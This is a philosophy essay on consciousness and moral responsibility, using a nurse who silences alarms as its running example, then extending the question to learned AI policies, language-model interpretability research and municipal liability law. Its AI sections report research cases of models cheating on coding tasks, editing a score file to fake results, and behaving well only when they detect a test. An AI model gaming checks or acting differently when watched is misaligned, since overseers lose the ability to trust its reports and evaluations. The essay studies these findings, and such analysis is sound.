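1. When information becomes conscious, the brain broadcasts it to many separate systems, including those for memory, planning and speech. This is the *global workspace* theory, which Levy says almost all neuroscientists working on the topic accept.
2. Information that stays unconscious reaches far fewer systems. It can still guide behaviour through *action scripts*, chains of learned movements in which each one triggers the next, as when a driver changes gear.
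3. A script responds only to the cues that the person built into it while learning. She can't adjust it to anything else, even something that she would at once see was important if she were aware of it.
4. Some philosophers hold that a person is responsible for what expresses her values. But an act expresses her values only if she could compare the facts that matter about it with her attitudes as a whole, and she can do this only with facts that her brain has broadcast.
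5. Others hold that she is responsible for what she controls. But to control an act in the sense that Fischer and Ravizza require, she must recognise a regular pattern of reasons, including moral ones, and a script does not let her do that.
6. So on either view, she is directly responsible only if she is conscious of the facts that give the act its moral character, or of what she takes those facts to be.

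Levy thinks this is also why Libet's work is irrelevant to responsibility. Responsibility requires that a person's conscious weighing of reasons make a difference to what she does, not that she start each movement consciously. Nothing in Libet's results suggests that this weighing makes no difference.

The thesis gives only a necessary condition for responsibility. Levy believes, for separate reasons to do with luck, that nobody is ever truly responsible for anything. He expects more people to accept the consciousness thesis than this view, and hopes the thesis will at least reduce unjust blame.

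The argument is strong when applied to the nurse pressing the button. At that moment, she had no information about the patient available to compare with her values. She would have recalled that one alarm in 400 is real if anyone had asked, but that knowledge was not affecting what she did. Step 5 is less secure. Fischer and Tognazzini think that a habit can be moderately responsive to reasons, and a well-trained habit may have moral cues built into it. If the nurse had learned to look up whenever a patient groaned, her script would have responded to some moral reasons without her noticing.

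Step 4 is also demanding. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, Levy takes a person's real self to be all her attitudes together, so no single attitude can represent her until she has tested it against the others. Yet people often act consciously without doing this. A man who snaps at his daughter after a bad day knows what he is saying, but he doesn't first compare it with everything he believes about being a father. Levy can reply that the man could have made the comparison. But then an act can count as his without having passed the test, and it becomes harder to see why an unconscious attitude that is central to a person's life could not represent her too.

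### Whether attitudes are ever conscious

In 2012, Matt King and Peter Carruthers argued that, on the best evidence, people are never conscious of their own beliefs, desires and decisions. Peters (2014), in *Conscious Propositional Attitudes and Moral Responsibility*, describes this as the claim that there are no conscious decisions, which would undermine responsibility if responsibility requires them.

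Carruthers has explained elsewhere how someone could make a decision without being directly aware of it. Suppose that a nurse says to herself, "From now on I'll look first." She is aware of the words, but on his view they are not the decision. They will change what she does only if she also believes she has made up her mind and wants to do what she has decided. That belief and desire lead her to act, and she is not directly aware of either. She learns about her own attitudes by interpreting what she says, imagines and does, much as she learns about other people's.

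Levy (2012), in *A role for consciousness after all*, replies that it doesn't matter how people come to know their attitudes. Even if the nurse has to interpret her own words, she reliably learns that she means to look first, and learning this affects what she does next. She can tell a colleague, remember it tomorrow and notice when she fails to look. An attitude whose content she never discovers has none of these effects. Levy thinks responsibility depends on these differences.

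This is a good answer, because nobody in a hospital inquiry needs to know whether the nurse's resolution was identical to the words in her head. But it leaves Levy relying on how widely information spreads through the mind, which is a matter of degree. That makes it harder to say why responsibility should begin exactly where awareness does.

### Values that work without awareness

In *Responsibility and Consciousness*, King and Carruthers (2022) accept the global workspace theory and agree that Parks was not responsible, but they give a different reason. During sleepwalking, the pathways that control movement are active while the areas that make decisions, and most of those that assess how much things matter, are shut down. So Parks's acts bypassed his values, unlike most unconscious processes in people who are awake.

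King and Carruthers's main example is attention. At a noisy party, someone deep in conversation will often notice when a stranger across the room mentions her name. She was not consciously following what the stranger said, so something must have been checking it against what matters to her. King and Carruthers describe a brain network that does this constantly. It weighs unattended sounds and memories against a person's goals and values, and interrupts her when one of them seems important enough. On this account, the date of the forgotten anniversary may have come up several times that week and been ranked below the woman's other concerns each time. If so, her husband has some reason to feel hurt.

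This gives attributionists a reply to Levy. Information can fail to become conscious because of what a person cares about, so failing to notice something may express her values, as Smith thought. King and Carruthers don't claim that it always does. They would blame the woman less if she was overwhelmed by serious problems at work than if she was busy with her fantasy football team.

They apply the same idea to parents who leave a child in a hot car. If the thought of the child was active but the parents attended to the thought of a meeting instead, they say, the parents may have lacked proper concern for the child under those circumstances. This goes too far, because what a person attends to depends on what she expects as well as on what she values. A father who has never forgotten his daughter, for example, has no reason to expect that he is forgetting her now.

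It is hard to infer a nurse's values from her failure to notice an alarm. Suppose, as a simplification, that the brain ranks a sound by multiplying the chance that it matters by how much it would matter. A nurse who has learned that one alarm in 400 is real will then give an alarm the same low rank as a nurse who cares half as much about her patients and works on a ward where one in 200 is real. We therefore can't tell from a missed alarm alone whether a nurse cares less about her patients or works where fewer alarms are real.

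An attributionist could answer that a nurse with the right values would still have treated a 30-second look as more important than her chart. But if the false alarms had made her less responsive than the odds of a real alarm justified, the low priority she gave the look need not reflect her values.

Levy's thesis therefore excuses people too easily when they fail to notice something because they don't care, while the attributionist reply could lead us to see indifference in people who have only got used to something. Levy's thesis probably excuses the nurse's press. It less clearly excuses her long failure to think about the habit, since she often had the facts about the alarms in mind.

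### How many people the thesis would excuse

Levy denies that the consciousness thesis excuses almost everyone just because people fail to notice much of what influences them. He uses an experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, who put theology students in much the same position as Taylor's Samantha. Of those told they were late for their talk, 10 per cent stopped to help the man in the doorway, against 63 per cent of those who had plenty of time. Levy says that the students may not have realised how much the hurry affected them, but they knew they were walking past a man who seemed to need help, which is enough to make them responsible.

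Caruso (2015), in *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility, then People are Less Responsible*, accepts the thesis but thinks Levy should excuse more people. In one of his examples, people unscrambled sentences containing words about rudeness, words about politeness or neither. They then had to report to an experimenter who was busy talking to someone. Of those who had read rude words, 67 per cent interrupted, compared with 16 per cent of those who had read polite words and 38 per cent of those who had read neither. None of them suspected that the words had affected them. Caruso thinks a person who interrupts may have some invented reason in mind and not see that he is being rude.

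The example supports Caruso only if the person really doesn't see this. Someone can be unaware of why he is impatient and still know that two people are talking and that he is breaking in. Researchers have also failed to replicate the results of many experiments of this type, so the size of such effects is uncertain. Still, Caruso has found a real difficulty, because Levy's excuse depends on which description of her act a person is aware of. The nurse knew during her early years that she was silencing alarms, but she may seldom have thought of it as leaving patients unchecked.

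### Implicit bias

Implicit bias is a useful test case for this dispute because, like a habit, it is a lasting tendency that can shape many acts. The term covers feelings and stereotypes about social groups that influence people without their noticing, and sometimes against their stated beliefs. Psychologists usually measure it indirectly, for example by timing people as they sort faces together with pleasant or unpleasant words.

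In a study by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005), people compared a man and a woman who had applied to be chief of police. One applicant was streetwise but had little formal education, and the other was well educated but not streetwise. People said that the job required whichever strength the man had, and they rated him as better qualified.

If one of these people sincerely believes in treating men and women equally, Levy would not hold him directly responsible for the sexism of his choice. The man consciously checked a sensible-sounding criterion against his values, but he never considered the preference that had led him to it, so he could neither reject nor control that preference. Levy also thinks that many implicit attitudes are too crude to deserve blame, because associating "men" with "career" falls short of believing that women should stay at home.

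King and Carruthers would blame him. They allow that implicit attitudes may be mere associations, but Carruthers thinks these attitudes are ordinary general beliefs, like "mosquitoes bite". People usually don't state them because of their other beliefs and their wish to look good. In support, King and Carruthers point out that people's stated attitudes are closer to their implicit ones when they have to answer quickly. They add that choosing a police chief involves far more than a single association. Whatever started the process, the man misjudged a qualified woman, and we can criticise him for that.

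The evidence is mixed on what implicit attitudes are. Levy argues that they differ in kind from beliefs, partly because they don't respond to the word "not". *A Patchier Picture Still* (2017) answers that some do. In one experiment, people who saw an instruction too briefly to be aware of it still tended to follow it, even when it told them *not* to pick a word. This weakens the claim that unconscious attitudes are always crude, but briefly following an instruction is very different from holding a belief about women.

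Perhaps the man's responsibility depends less on what kind of attitude he has than on how he responds when he finds out about it. If someone shows him that his criterion changed with the applicant's sex and he still defends his choice, the preference is fully his. If he is dismayed and changes his mind, Levy's description of him seems more accurate. Even then, his decision was unfair, and he owes it to the woman to reconsider her application.

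### How people judge bias, and whether changing it helps

Daryl Cameron, Keith Payne and Joshua Knobe tested how much awareness matters to ordinary people. In experiments published in 2010, they described racial discrimination by someone with an implicit bias. They told some participants that such biases are unconscious, told others that they are automatic, meaning hard to control, and gave a third group no theory. Participants who were told that the bias was unconscious held the person less responsible than the other two groups did.

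So people do treat lack of awareness as a partial excuse, and a better one than difficulty of control. This fits Levy's view better than his critics', but it can't show that people are right. King and Carruthers remark about similar findings that consciousness might not be necessary for responsibility even if most people thought it was. People might also see unawareness as a sign of something else, such as the absence of ill will. Joshua Shepherd notes in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility* that a philosopher can defend a link between consciousness and free will and still think ordinary ideas about it are partly wrong. Whoever is right, the experiments suggest that an employer who tells staff their biases are unconscious may lead them to excuse one another.

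It is also uncertain how much the biases that psychologists measure affect what people do. In 2019 Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, of attempts to change people's scores on implicit measures. They used network meta-analysis, which can compare procedures that no single study has tested side by side. The procedures could change the scores, but usually by less than 0.30 standard deviations. Most studies used a single short session and looked only for immediate effects. The procedures made hardly any difference to behaviour, and where behaviour changed, the change in scores did not explain it.

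This is good evidence against assuming that a course which improves someone's score will make her treat people more fairly. It does not show that bias has no effect on behaviour, because the studies may have changed the scores too little or too briefly, or measured behaviour too crudely, to detect a link. King and Carruthers cite an earlier review that found only small effects of implicit attitudes on behaviour, and a reply that small effects add up. For example, if bias lowers a qualified woman's chance of getting a job from 50 to 48 per cent, nobody could detect it in one interview, but over 10,000 such applications women would get 200 fewer jobs.

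We can't tell from these figures whom to blame for a particular decision. If an interviewer's score predicts his behaviour only weakly, a high score is poor evidence that bias decided a given case. We therefore can't use the score to blame him or to excuse him, since Levy's excuse applies only if an attitude he was unaware of shaped the decision.

The findings are more useful for deciding what a person should do about a bias once she has heard of it. Uhlmann and Cohen also asked some people to commit to their criteria before learning the applicant's sex, and the discrimination disappeared. Committing early kept a hidden preference from affecting their criteria, even though they had not detected it in themselves. The nurse could have taken a similar precaution by training herself to look at the bed first. An interviewer who knows of this result and still settles his criteria after meeting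 the applicants may be unaware of any bias as he chooses, but he knows how he is choosing and could do it differently.

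## Whether an AI system can be responsible for its learned policy

Suppose the hospital replaces the nurse with a computer program that responds to each alarm by either silencing it or sending someone to check the patient. Engineers trained the program instead of writing rules for these decisions, so it acts from a learned policy, π(a|s), which gives each action a probability in each situation. One night it silences a real alarm, and the patient is harmed. The nurse had chosen to silence alarms in her early years, and she could have stopped to think about her habit. It is much less clear that the program ever chose anything, or that it could think about its policy.

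### How training forms a policy

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for each, and an algorithm makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. Suppose the engineers give the program +1 for silencing a false alarm, since that saves somebody a trip, and −P for silencing a real one. Checking earns 0. One alarm in 400 is real, so the average reward for silencing is

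(399/400) × 1 − (1/400) × P = (399 − P)/400

Silencing therefore pays on average if P is below 399. With P = 100, the average reward is 0.7475.

The program stores a score, h, for silencing and compares it with a fixed score of 0 for checking. A function called a *softmax* turns the two scores into probabilities:

π(silence) = e^h / (e^h + 1)

Before training, h is 0 and the program silences half of all alarms. A *policy-gradient* algorithm calculates how steeply the average reward rises as h rises, then changes h by that slope times a step size, here 1. The slope is π(silence) × π(check) × 0.7475 = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7475 ≈ 0.187, so the first step raises h to about 0.187 and the probability of silencing from 0.50 to about 0.55. After about 75 steps, that probability reaches 0.98. If the engineers had set P at 1,000, the first step would have lowered it to about 0.41, and the program would have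 learned to check.

In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the average reward from the alarms that the program silences. If the program silences 400 alarms during training, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them is real. In that case, it would learn to silence alarms no matter how large P was, for much the same reason that the nurse's years without an incident gave her so little information.

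### Two agents with the same policy

Like the nurse's habit, the program's policy grew out of thousands of separate episodes and now works without fresh deliberation. But the nurse had reasons for silencing the early alarms, such as letting a patient sleep. The program's early actions were random, and it repeated the rewarded ones because an algorithm had raised their scores. In this respect its policy is more like an automatic routine, which a person never chose for a reason. But unlike the routine of probing a tooth with the tongue, the policy depends on its results, since a larger penalty would have produced a different policy.

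It can also look like a personal policy, such as the colleague's policy of checking only repeated alarms. Suppose the engineers let the program detect whether an alarm is a repeat. By the colleague's figures, nine in ten real alarms sound again but only one in twenty false ones do, so about one repeated alarm in 23 is real. Silencing a repeat is then better only if P is below about 22. With P = 100, the program learns to silence first alarms and check repeats, as the colleague does. He had reasons for his policy, none of which the program considered. So we can't tell from π alone whether an agent has a personal policy.

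A *large language model*, such as Anthropic's Claude, also has a learned policy. For this policy, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model to predict human writing, and then use reinforcement learning and other methods to make it behave as a helpful assistant. Unlike the alarm program, the model can discuss the interests of patients, compare policies and say which it would follow. This makes it a more serious candidate for responsibility.

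### Responsible agents without minds of their own

People already hold companies responsible without supposing that companies have experiences. In "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979), the philosopher Peter French argues that a company can act for its own reasons because it has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart showing who decides what and rules for recognising a decision as the company's. French imagines three executives voting on whether an oil company should join a uranium cartel, each for personal reasons. If they vote to join, and the vote follows the company's procedures and fits its established policies, French says the company has joined for its own reasons. On this account, a standing policy helps to make the act the company's.

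In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit use a voting problem to answer the possible objection that the company's reasons are only those of its executives. Suppose a hospital committee will let staff silence first alarms if and only if real alarms usually repeat and the time saved will go to sicker patients. Its three members vote as follows.

| Member | Real alarms usually repeat | Time saved will go to sicker patients | Silence first alarms |
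|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each of the two conditions, but a majority also rejects the policy that follows from them. To be consistent, the committee has to overrule a majority on at least one of these votes. If it follows the votes on the conditions, it adopts a policy that two of its three members oppose, so the policy belongs to the committee in a sense in which it does not belong to its members.

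List and Pettit hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge what is good or bad about the options on the evidence available, and has the control needed to choose between them. They do not include consciousness among these conditions. In "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021), List tentatively applied the same approach to AI systems, and suggested that consciousness would matter more to whether they deserve a strong moral status of their own. The alarm program fails the second condition because it has a score for silencing but cannot judge whether silencing is right. A language model can at least produce such judgements.

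The comparison with companies may show that an agent can be responsible without a consciousness of its own, but not that an agent can be responsible when no part of it is conscious. A committee understands what it is deciding because its members do, and they are conscious. List must also claim that members contribute their capacity for moral judgement and that their conscious experience is not essential. That may be true, but companies are poor evidence for it because their members always have both.

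Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) define agency less demandingly in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a group as one agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. They apply this to a common design in reinforcement learning. One part, the critic, learns to predict rewards accurately, and the other, the actor, picks the actions for which the critic predicts the highest reward. Neither aims at the reward itself, but together they behave like a single agent that does. To avoid counting everything as an agent, they also define a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour changes with its circumstances. The alarm program seems to qualify during training, when a larger P changes what it learns. Once training stops, its policy stays the same even if the hospital starts to care far more about missed patients.

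Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes two measures for investigating harm that an autonomous system has caused. *Agency* is how much the system's choices could have changed the probability of the harm, and the *intention quotient* is how close its policy came to making the harm as likely as possible. On the night of the accident, the alarm program could have made neglecting the patient certain or impossible, so its agency was 1. It silenced alarms like his with probability 0.98, so its intention quotient was 0.98. This high quotient is not strong evidence that the program aimed to neglect him, because it silenced false alarms just as readily and nothing in it distinguished his alarm from those. Cano Córdoba also generates similar situations for comparison, which would show this. The measures help investigators rule out bad luck, but a high score does not establish that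 the system understood what it was doing.

### Keshet's argument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models lack the kind of agency that responsibility requires. His argument runs:

1. Moral responsibility requires *commitment-bearing agency*, which means that an agent's acts express commitments it can answer for.
2. Such agency requires *intrinsic intentionality* and the capacity to regard one's acts as one's own.
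3. An agent of this kind has the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack intrinsic intentionality and cannot regard their acts as their own, so they lack this free will.
5. So language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the first premise by contrasting someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The nurse's press falls between the two, since it expressed no commitment that she was aware of. But the premise can be read as describing the kind of agent she must be, and on that reading it need not excuse her, because she can look back at what she did and acknowledge it as hers.

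Intrinsic intentionality, in the second premise, is the way a thought is about something for the person who thinks it. If someone thinks there is a dog in the yard and there is none, she is mistaken. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only malfunctioning, because its reading is about temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet calls this second kind of meaning *derived*. The premise fits individual people, but it is hard to reconcile with his conclusion, which leaves responsibility for AI with designers, deployers, users and institutions. If an institution's decisions have meaning only through the people who interpret them, the premise excludes institutions from responsibility as well. He could say that he means the people inside them, but then he has to reject French's view and List and Pettit's.

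The third premise is close to a definition. Keshet does not require free acts to be uncaused, so he cannot object to language models merely because they are machines. Whether the argument succeeds depends on the fourth premise.

Keshet relies partly on older arguments for that premise. John Searle held that following rules for manipulating symbols does not amount to understanding them, and Stevan Harnad held that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own. Keshet grants that some models also process images and sound, but cites evidence that they still depend mostly on text. He also points out that a model produces its answers by calculating a probability for every possible next token and drawing one at random, or by a similar procedure. He argues that this randomness makes the output vary but does not make the model weigh alternatives or endorse one. Keshet thinks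 that writing out intermediate reasoning does not change this, because the model produces each step in the same way.

A functionalist would object that a state counts as a belief or a commitment because of its causal role, so a system with the right organisation has commitments whatever it is made of. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. This answers a behaviourist but not a functionalist, who cares about what happens between input and output. He adds that even the right organisation would not be enough without intrinsic meaning and ownership. That may be so, but a functionalist thinks meaning and ownership consist in such organisation, and Keshet gives no separate argument against this.

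A compatibilist would object that responsibility requires only that an agent respond to reasons in the right way. Keshet accepts this standard and says that models do not meet it, because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. But a statistical process can still respond to reasons. Describing how a model calculates its probabilities does not settle whether the model responds to reasons, so we would have to apply Fischer and Ravizza's test.

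### From the sampled output to the policy

Keshet is right that drawing a token at random is not choosing it. This is a good reason not to treat a single output as a choice, but it does not rule out responsibility for the policy. Suppose a nurse tosses a coin at every alarm and checks the patient only if it lands heads. She doesn't choose how the coin lands, but she is responsible for using it to decide whether to check her patients. Engineers can also remove the randomness by making a model always take the most probable token. The model would then give the same answer every time, but this would hardly make it more responsible for that answer.

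Keshet also says that sampling plays no part in training. This is true when a model learns to predict text, because it always continues from what a person wrote. In reinforcement learning, however, rewards for the model's own samples change its policy, so a sample that nobody chose can make similar samples more likely later.

His claim about meaning does apply to the policy. If nothing in a model means anything to it, a probability of 0.98 expresses no more commitment than a single output does. His case against responsibility for a learned policy therefore depends on the claim about intrinsic intentionality, and the point about sampling adds little. That claim is hard to test. The conditions that other theories set for responsibility are easier to investigate, and researchers have recently found evidence about several of them.

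### Whether models have stable values

Attributionists would ask whether a model's policy expresses values of its own. The alarm program's 0.98 reflects only the value the engineers chose for P. It is harder to rule out that language models have their own values, because training on a narrow task sometimes changes how they behave in unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 per cent of the time. This hardly happened when the users in the training examples had asked for flawed code for a computer security class. Since what the model learned depended on the apparent purpose of the code, it seems to have learned something more like a character trait than a way of writing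 code.

Researchers at Anthropic have found traces of such traits inside models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed a way to list the words a model is disposed to say, whether or not it says them. They used it on a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. When they asked for an ordinary function to check credit-card numbers, with no test to cheat on, the leading words as the model began its answer included *fake*, *secretly* and *fraud*. In a version without this training, they included *code* and *request*. Hume thought blame needs something durable behind an act, and this result is some evidence of a lasting disposition in a case where the model did nothing wrong.

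After safety training, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked independently on code. This inconsistency does not rule out stable values, because people can also be honest with their friends and dishonest on their tax returns. A second experiment raises a more serious doubt. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the opening of its answer so that it began by picking the option it had rejected. The word *BUT* became prominent inside the model, but in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected option. It almost never went on to defend a factual error that the researchers had written for it. A person who cared about animals would probably have taken the words back. The model's preference therefore affected its internal activity but had little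 control over what it said next, which supports Keshet's doubts about commitment.

Developers can strengthen the connection between a model's stated principles and its conduct. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through about 10,000 tasks and trained it to write a short reflection on the principles that applied, but did not train it on how to finish the tasks. Later, without interrupting it, they asked it to report on work in which an agent had invented a software bug. On a scale where 1 means openly presenting the invention as real, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they suppressed the model's internal patterns for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose back to 0.22. This is good evidence that the principles it had learned to state were affecting its conduct.

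A language model's assistant training is more like an upbringing than like the overnight replacement of Jason's values by neuroscientists in Miller's example. Jason had a kind character for the neuroscientists to override, but a language model does not seem to favour any one point of view before this training. The analogy with upbringing is imperfect, because developers can inspect a model's dispositions and adjust them. Still, if people can be responsible for values they owe to their upbringing, the origin of a model's values does not by itself excuse the model.

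### Whether models respond to reasons

The alarm program lacks the receptivity to moral reasons that Fischer and Ravizza require. It responds only to the trace and to whether the alarm is a repeat. If a patient's wife shouted for help, the program could not respond, because the engineers gave it no such input.

Language models recognise a much wider range of reasons. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, a user mentioned having taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and no longer feeling pain. At a normal dose of 1,000 milligrams, words such as *safe* were prominent inside the model while it was still processing the message. At 8,000 milligrams, the prominent words included *unsafe*, *dangerous* and *WARNING*. Because the model stayed the same and only the reason changed, this is close to the test Fischer and Ravizza propose. A version without assistant training showed no such difference at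 that point in the message.

It is harder to establish which reasons a model acts on. Gurnee and colleagues report that models sometimes recognise that they are in a test, and that *fake* or *fictional* then appears among their internal words. Suppressing these words can bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not shown. Such a model may have behaved well for the wrong reason, because it detected a test, like an employee who checks her patients only during inspections. Good conduct in tests is therefore weak evidence that a model responds to moral reasons, unless researchers can show that it did not recognise the test.

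Fischer and Ravizza also require an agent to see itself as a fair target of praise and blame. A model can write that it deserves blame, but it may only be repeating what people wrote in its training data. A low reward is not much like blame either, because the algorithm changes the policy whether or not the model accepts the criticism. Current models therefore meet the first part of this theory better than the second, since they recognise many reasons but nobody has shown that they take responsibility in the required sense.

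### A workspace in a language model

Levy argues that an agent is responsible for an act only if the facts that make it right or wrong are available throughout the agent's mind. He bases this on global workspace theory, so it matters whether a language model has anything like a workspace. For each token, Gurnee and colleagues calculated the pattern of internal activity that, on average over 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. They call the space of these patterns the *J-space*. Typically about 25 of the patterns are active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

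In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its pattern for *Spanish* with its pattern for *French*. When asked which language the passage was in, Claude said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The replacement changed what Claude reported and inferred about the language, but not the practised activity of writing in it.

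Another experiment is closer to the nurse's habit. Claude can continue a text with short lines and break each line at about the right length, so something in it must track the length. No numbers appeared in the J-space while it did this. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared there, and changing them changed Claude's answer but never moved the line breaks. Claude was using the line length to place the breaks, but did not make it available for report until somebody asked.

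People can sometimes override a habit, and the J-space seems to play a part in something similar. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a passage hinted at France and Claude had to name a different country. When the researchers removed the pattern for France at an early stage of processing, Claude could still name France if asked to, but it wrongly named France about five times as often when it had to name another country, apparently because it needed the pattern to hold back the obvious answer.

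If these results hold, Levy's thesis implies different verdicts on different outputs of the same model. He would excuse a model for what it does by a routine that bypasses the workspace, as he would excuse the nurse for the press. Other outputs look less excusable. In one test, a model that was supposed to improve a system's performance edited the file of scores instead, and *manipulation* appeared in the J-space as it typed the false figures. The word's presence there does not prove that it influenced what the model did. *Spanish* was also in the J-space while Claude continued the Spanish passage, but it had no effect on the continuation. To satisfy Levy, researchers would have to change the pattern for *manipulation* and see whether the model then acted differently.

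The commentators disagree about how much the experiments establish. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, think the J-space makes information globally available, as their theory requires, and see early signs that Claude monitors itself. But they point out that activity in the model runs in one direction through its layers, while loops sustain activity in the brain. They add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, and so probably no sense of being the same self over time.

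In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long separate three claims. They find strong evidence that models have a privileged set of representations, which they can report and reason with. They are not yet convinced that these representations form a unified stream, in which earlier contents shape later ones through shared mechanisms. A full global workspace would require still more, including specialised modules that all receive the same information. The claim about a unified stream matters most for Levy, because an agent must be able to compare the relevant facts with her attitudes as a whole. If some representations served arithmetic and others served storytelling, with little contact between them, a model could report all of them and still be unable to make that comparison.

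Anthropic carried out this research on its own models and invited the commentaries. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has reproduced some of the findings on a model with publicly available parameters, so they are less likely to be peculiar to Claude. The J-space covers only concepts that a single token can name, and nobody yet knows how information gets into it. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience. Levy's thesis doesn't require it, but applying the thesis here does require settling whether the workspace is unified.

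### One answer for many users

The nurse went years without considering her habit as a whole, whereas Anthropic asks Claude to consider the whole range of cases before it answers one. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and conduct Anthropic wants Claude to have, notes that Claude usually cannot check who is writing to it. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message in that context and ask which response policy would be best overall. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to harm others. It can grant other requests even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit large.

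Suppose 400 people ask how to silence a certain hospital monitor. Of these, 399 are looking after a relative whose sensor keeps slipping, and one wants to harm a patient. If an answer does 1 unit of good for each honest sender and P units of harm through the other, answering everyone is better than refusing everyone only if P is below 399. The alarm program's training depended on the same calculation, but the program never considered it. Claude can question the figures and look for a better policy, such as telling everyone to call the ward staff and explaining how to stop the sensor slipping.

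Policy-level reasoning suits Claude better than it suits a nurse, because all copies of a model have the same parameters. As Anthropic points out, their choices are therefore highly correlated, and consistent mistakes add up. If Claude misjudges a kind of message, it will probably do so for nearly everyone who sends it, whereas a nurse's colleagues may still correctly judge a kind of alarm that she gets wrong.

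The constitution is evidence of what Anthropic wants, but it does not prove that Claude reasons this way. Anthropic uses it to train later versions of Claude, and explains the reasons for its guidance in the hope that those versions will judge well in new situations. The experiment with reflections suggests that this kind of training can affect conduct. Researchers would still have to show that Claude's view of the best policy produces its answers and is not just a plausible explanation of them. The same doubt applies to people's explanations of their own habits.

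If they could show this, Claude would have something closer to a personal policy than the nurse's habit was, because it would have approved a general way of responding for reasons it could state. It would still differ in one way from a person who adopts a policy in Bratman's account, who can remember the policy, keep to it next week and notice when she breaks it. A conversation does not change Claude's parameters, so the copy that settles on a policy cannot pass it on unless somebody gives Claude a record of it. Without a record, another copy will respond in the same way only if it reaches the same conclusion again. Claude might still be answerable for the policy within a conversation, where a user can ask for its reasons and it can change its mind. There is less basis for holding it responsible for keeping the policy over time, and Anthropic, which describes itself as "ultimately responsible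 for Claude", does not ask it to bear that responsibility alone.

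## Who answers for a policy that nobody chose

If the alarm program cannot be held responsible for its learned policy, the patient's family will turn to the hospital that installed it and the company that trained it. Both can say they never decided to ignore the patient. Organisations used this defence long before AI, because many of their practices develop without anyone adopting them. Legislators and judges have had to decide when the defence is good enough.

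### A city's policy or custom

Section 1983, a U.S. federal law dating from 1871, lets people sue those who use government power to violate their federal rights. In *Monell v. Department of Social Services of the City of New York* (1978), employees sued because the city made pregnant women take unpaid leave before they had any medical reason to. The Supreme Court held that a city is liable when carrying out its "policy or custom" inflicts the injury, but not merely because it employs the person who did the harm.

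Private employers are usually liable in that second way when an employee injures someone while working. The justices mentioned two common reasons for the rule. Employers who pay for accidents try harder to prevent them, and the rule spreads the cost across the community instead of leaving it with the victim. But in 1871 Congress had heard similar arguments for making towns pay for damage by rioters, and had rejected that proposal.

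A city can be liable for a custom that no official ever approved if the custom is so settled that it has the force of law.

Suppose that the nurse works in the medical wing of a city jail, where patients have a constitutional right to care, and that missing the real alarm violated that right. Her own habit is not the city's policy. In *Oklahoma City v. Tuttle* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the wrongful acts of one employee with no authority to make policy do not prove that a policy exists. If every nurse in the wing had silenced alarms for years in front of the supervisors, the family could argue that this had become the custom.

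They might also blame the jail for training its nurses badly. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Canton v. Harris* (1989), a woman sued an Ohio city because its police had not got her medical help while she was in custody. The city's written policy told the jailer to send anyone who needed care to hospital, with a supervisor's permission, and the Court saw nothing unlawful in that. But it accepted that a failure to train people to apply a lawful policy can itself be a policy. The person suing has to prove three things:

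- The training was inadequate for the tasks that the officers had to perform.
- The failure showed "deliberate indifference" to the rights of the people they dealt with.
- The failure actually caused the injury.

The second requirement is the hardest to meet. The Court's example is a city that arms its police and knows they will have to arrest fleeing suspects. The officers so obviously need to be taught when they may shoot that failing to teach them could count as deliberate indifference. The need for training may also become obvious because officers keep violating people's rights. In a separate opinion that UMKC School of Law describes as influential, Justice O'Connor suggested limiting such claims to duties that the city knows its employees have already violated or that arise in situations an employee is certain to face.

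The causal requirement stops people from blaming every injury on a policy. As an opinion in *Tuttle* pointed out, no Oklahoma City policeman would have shot anyone if the city did not have a "policy" of running a police force. The requirement would also give the jail a good defence. The nurse got up for every alarm in her first months, so her initial training seems to have worked. The family would have to show that the jail should have expected nurses to stop checking after thousands of false alarms, and that a refresher course would have changed what this nurse did.

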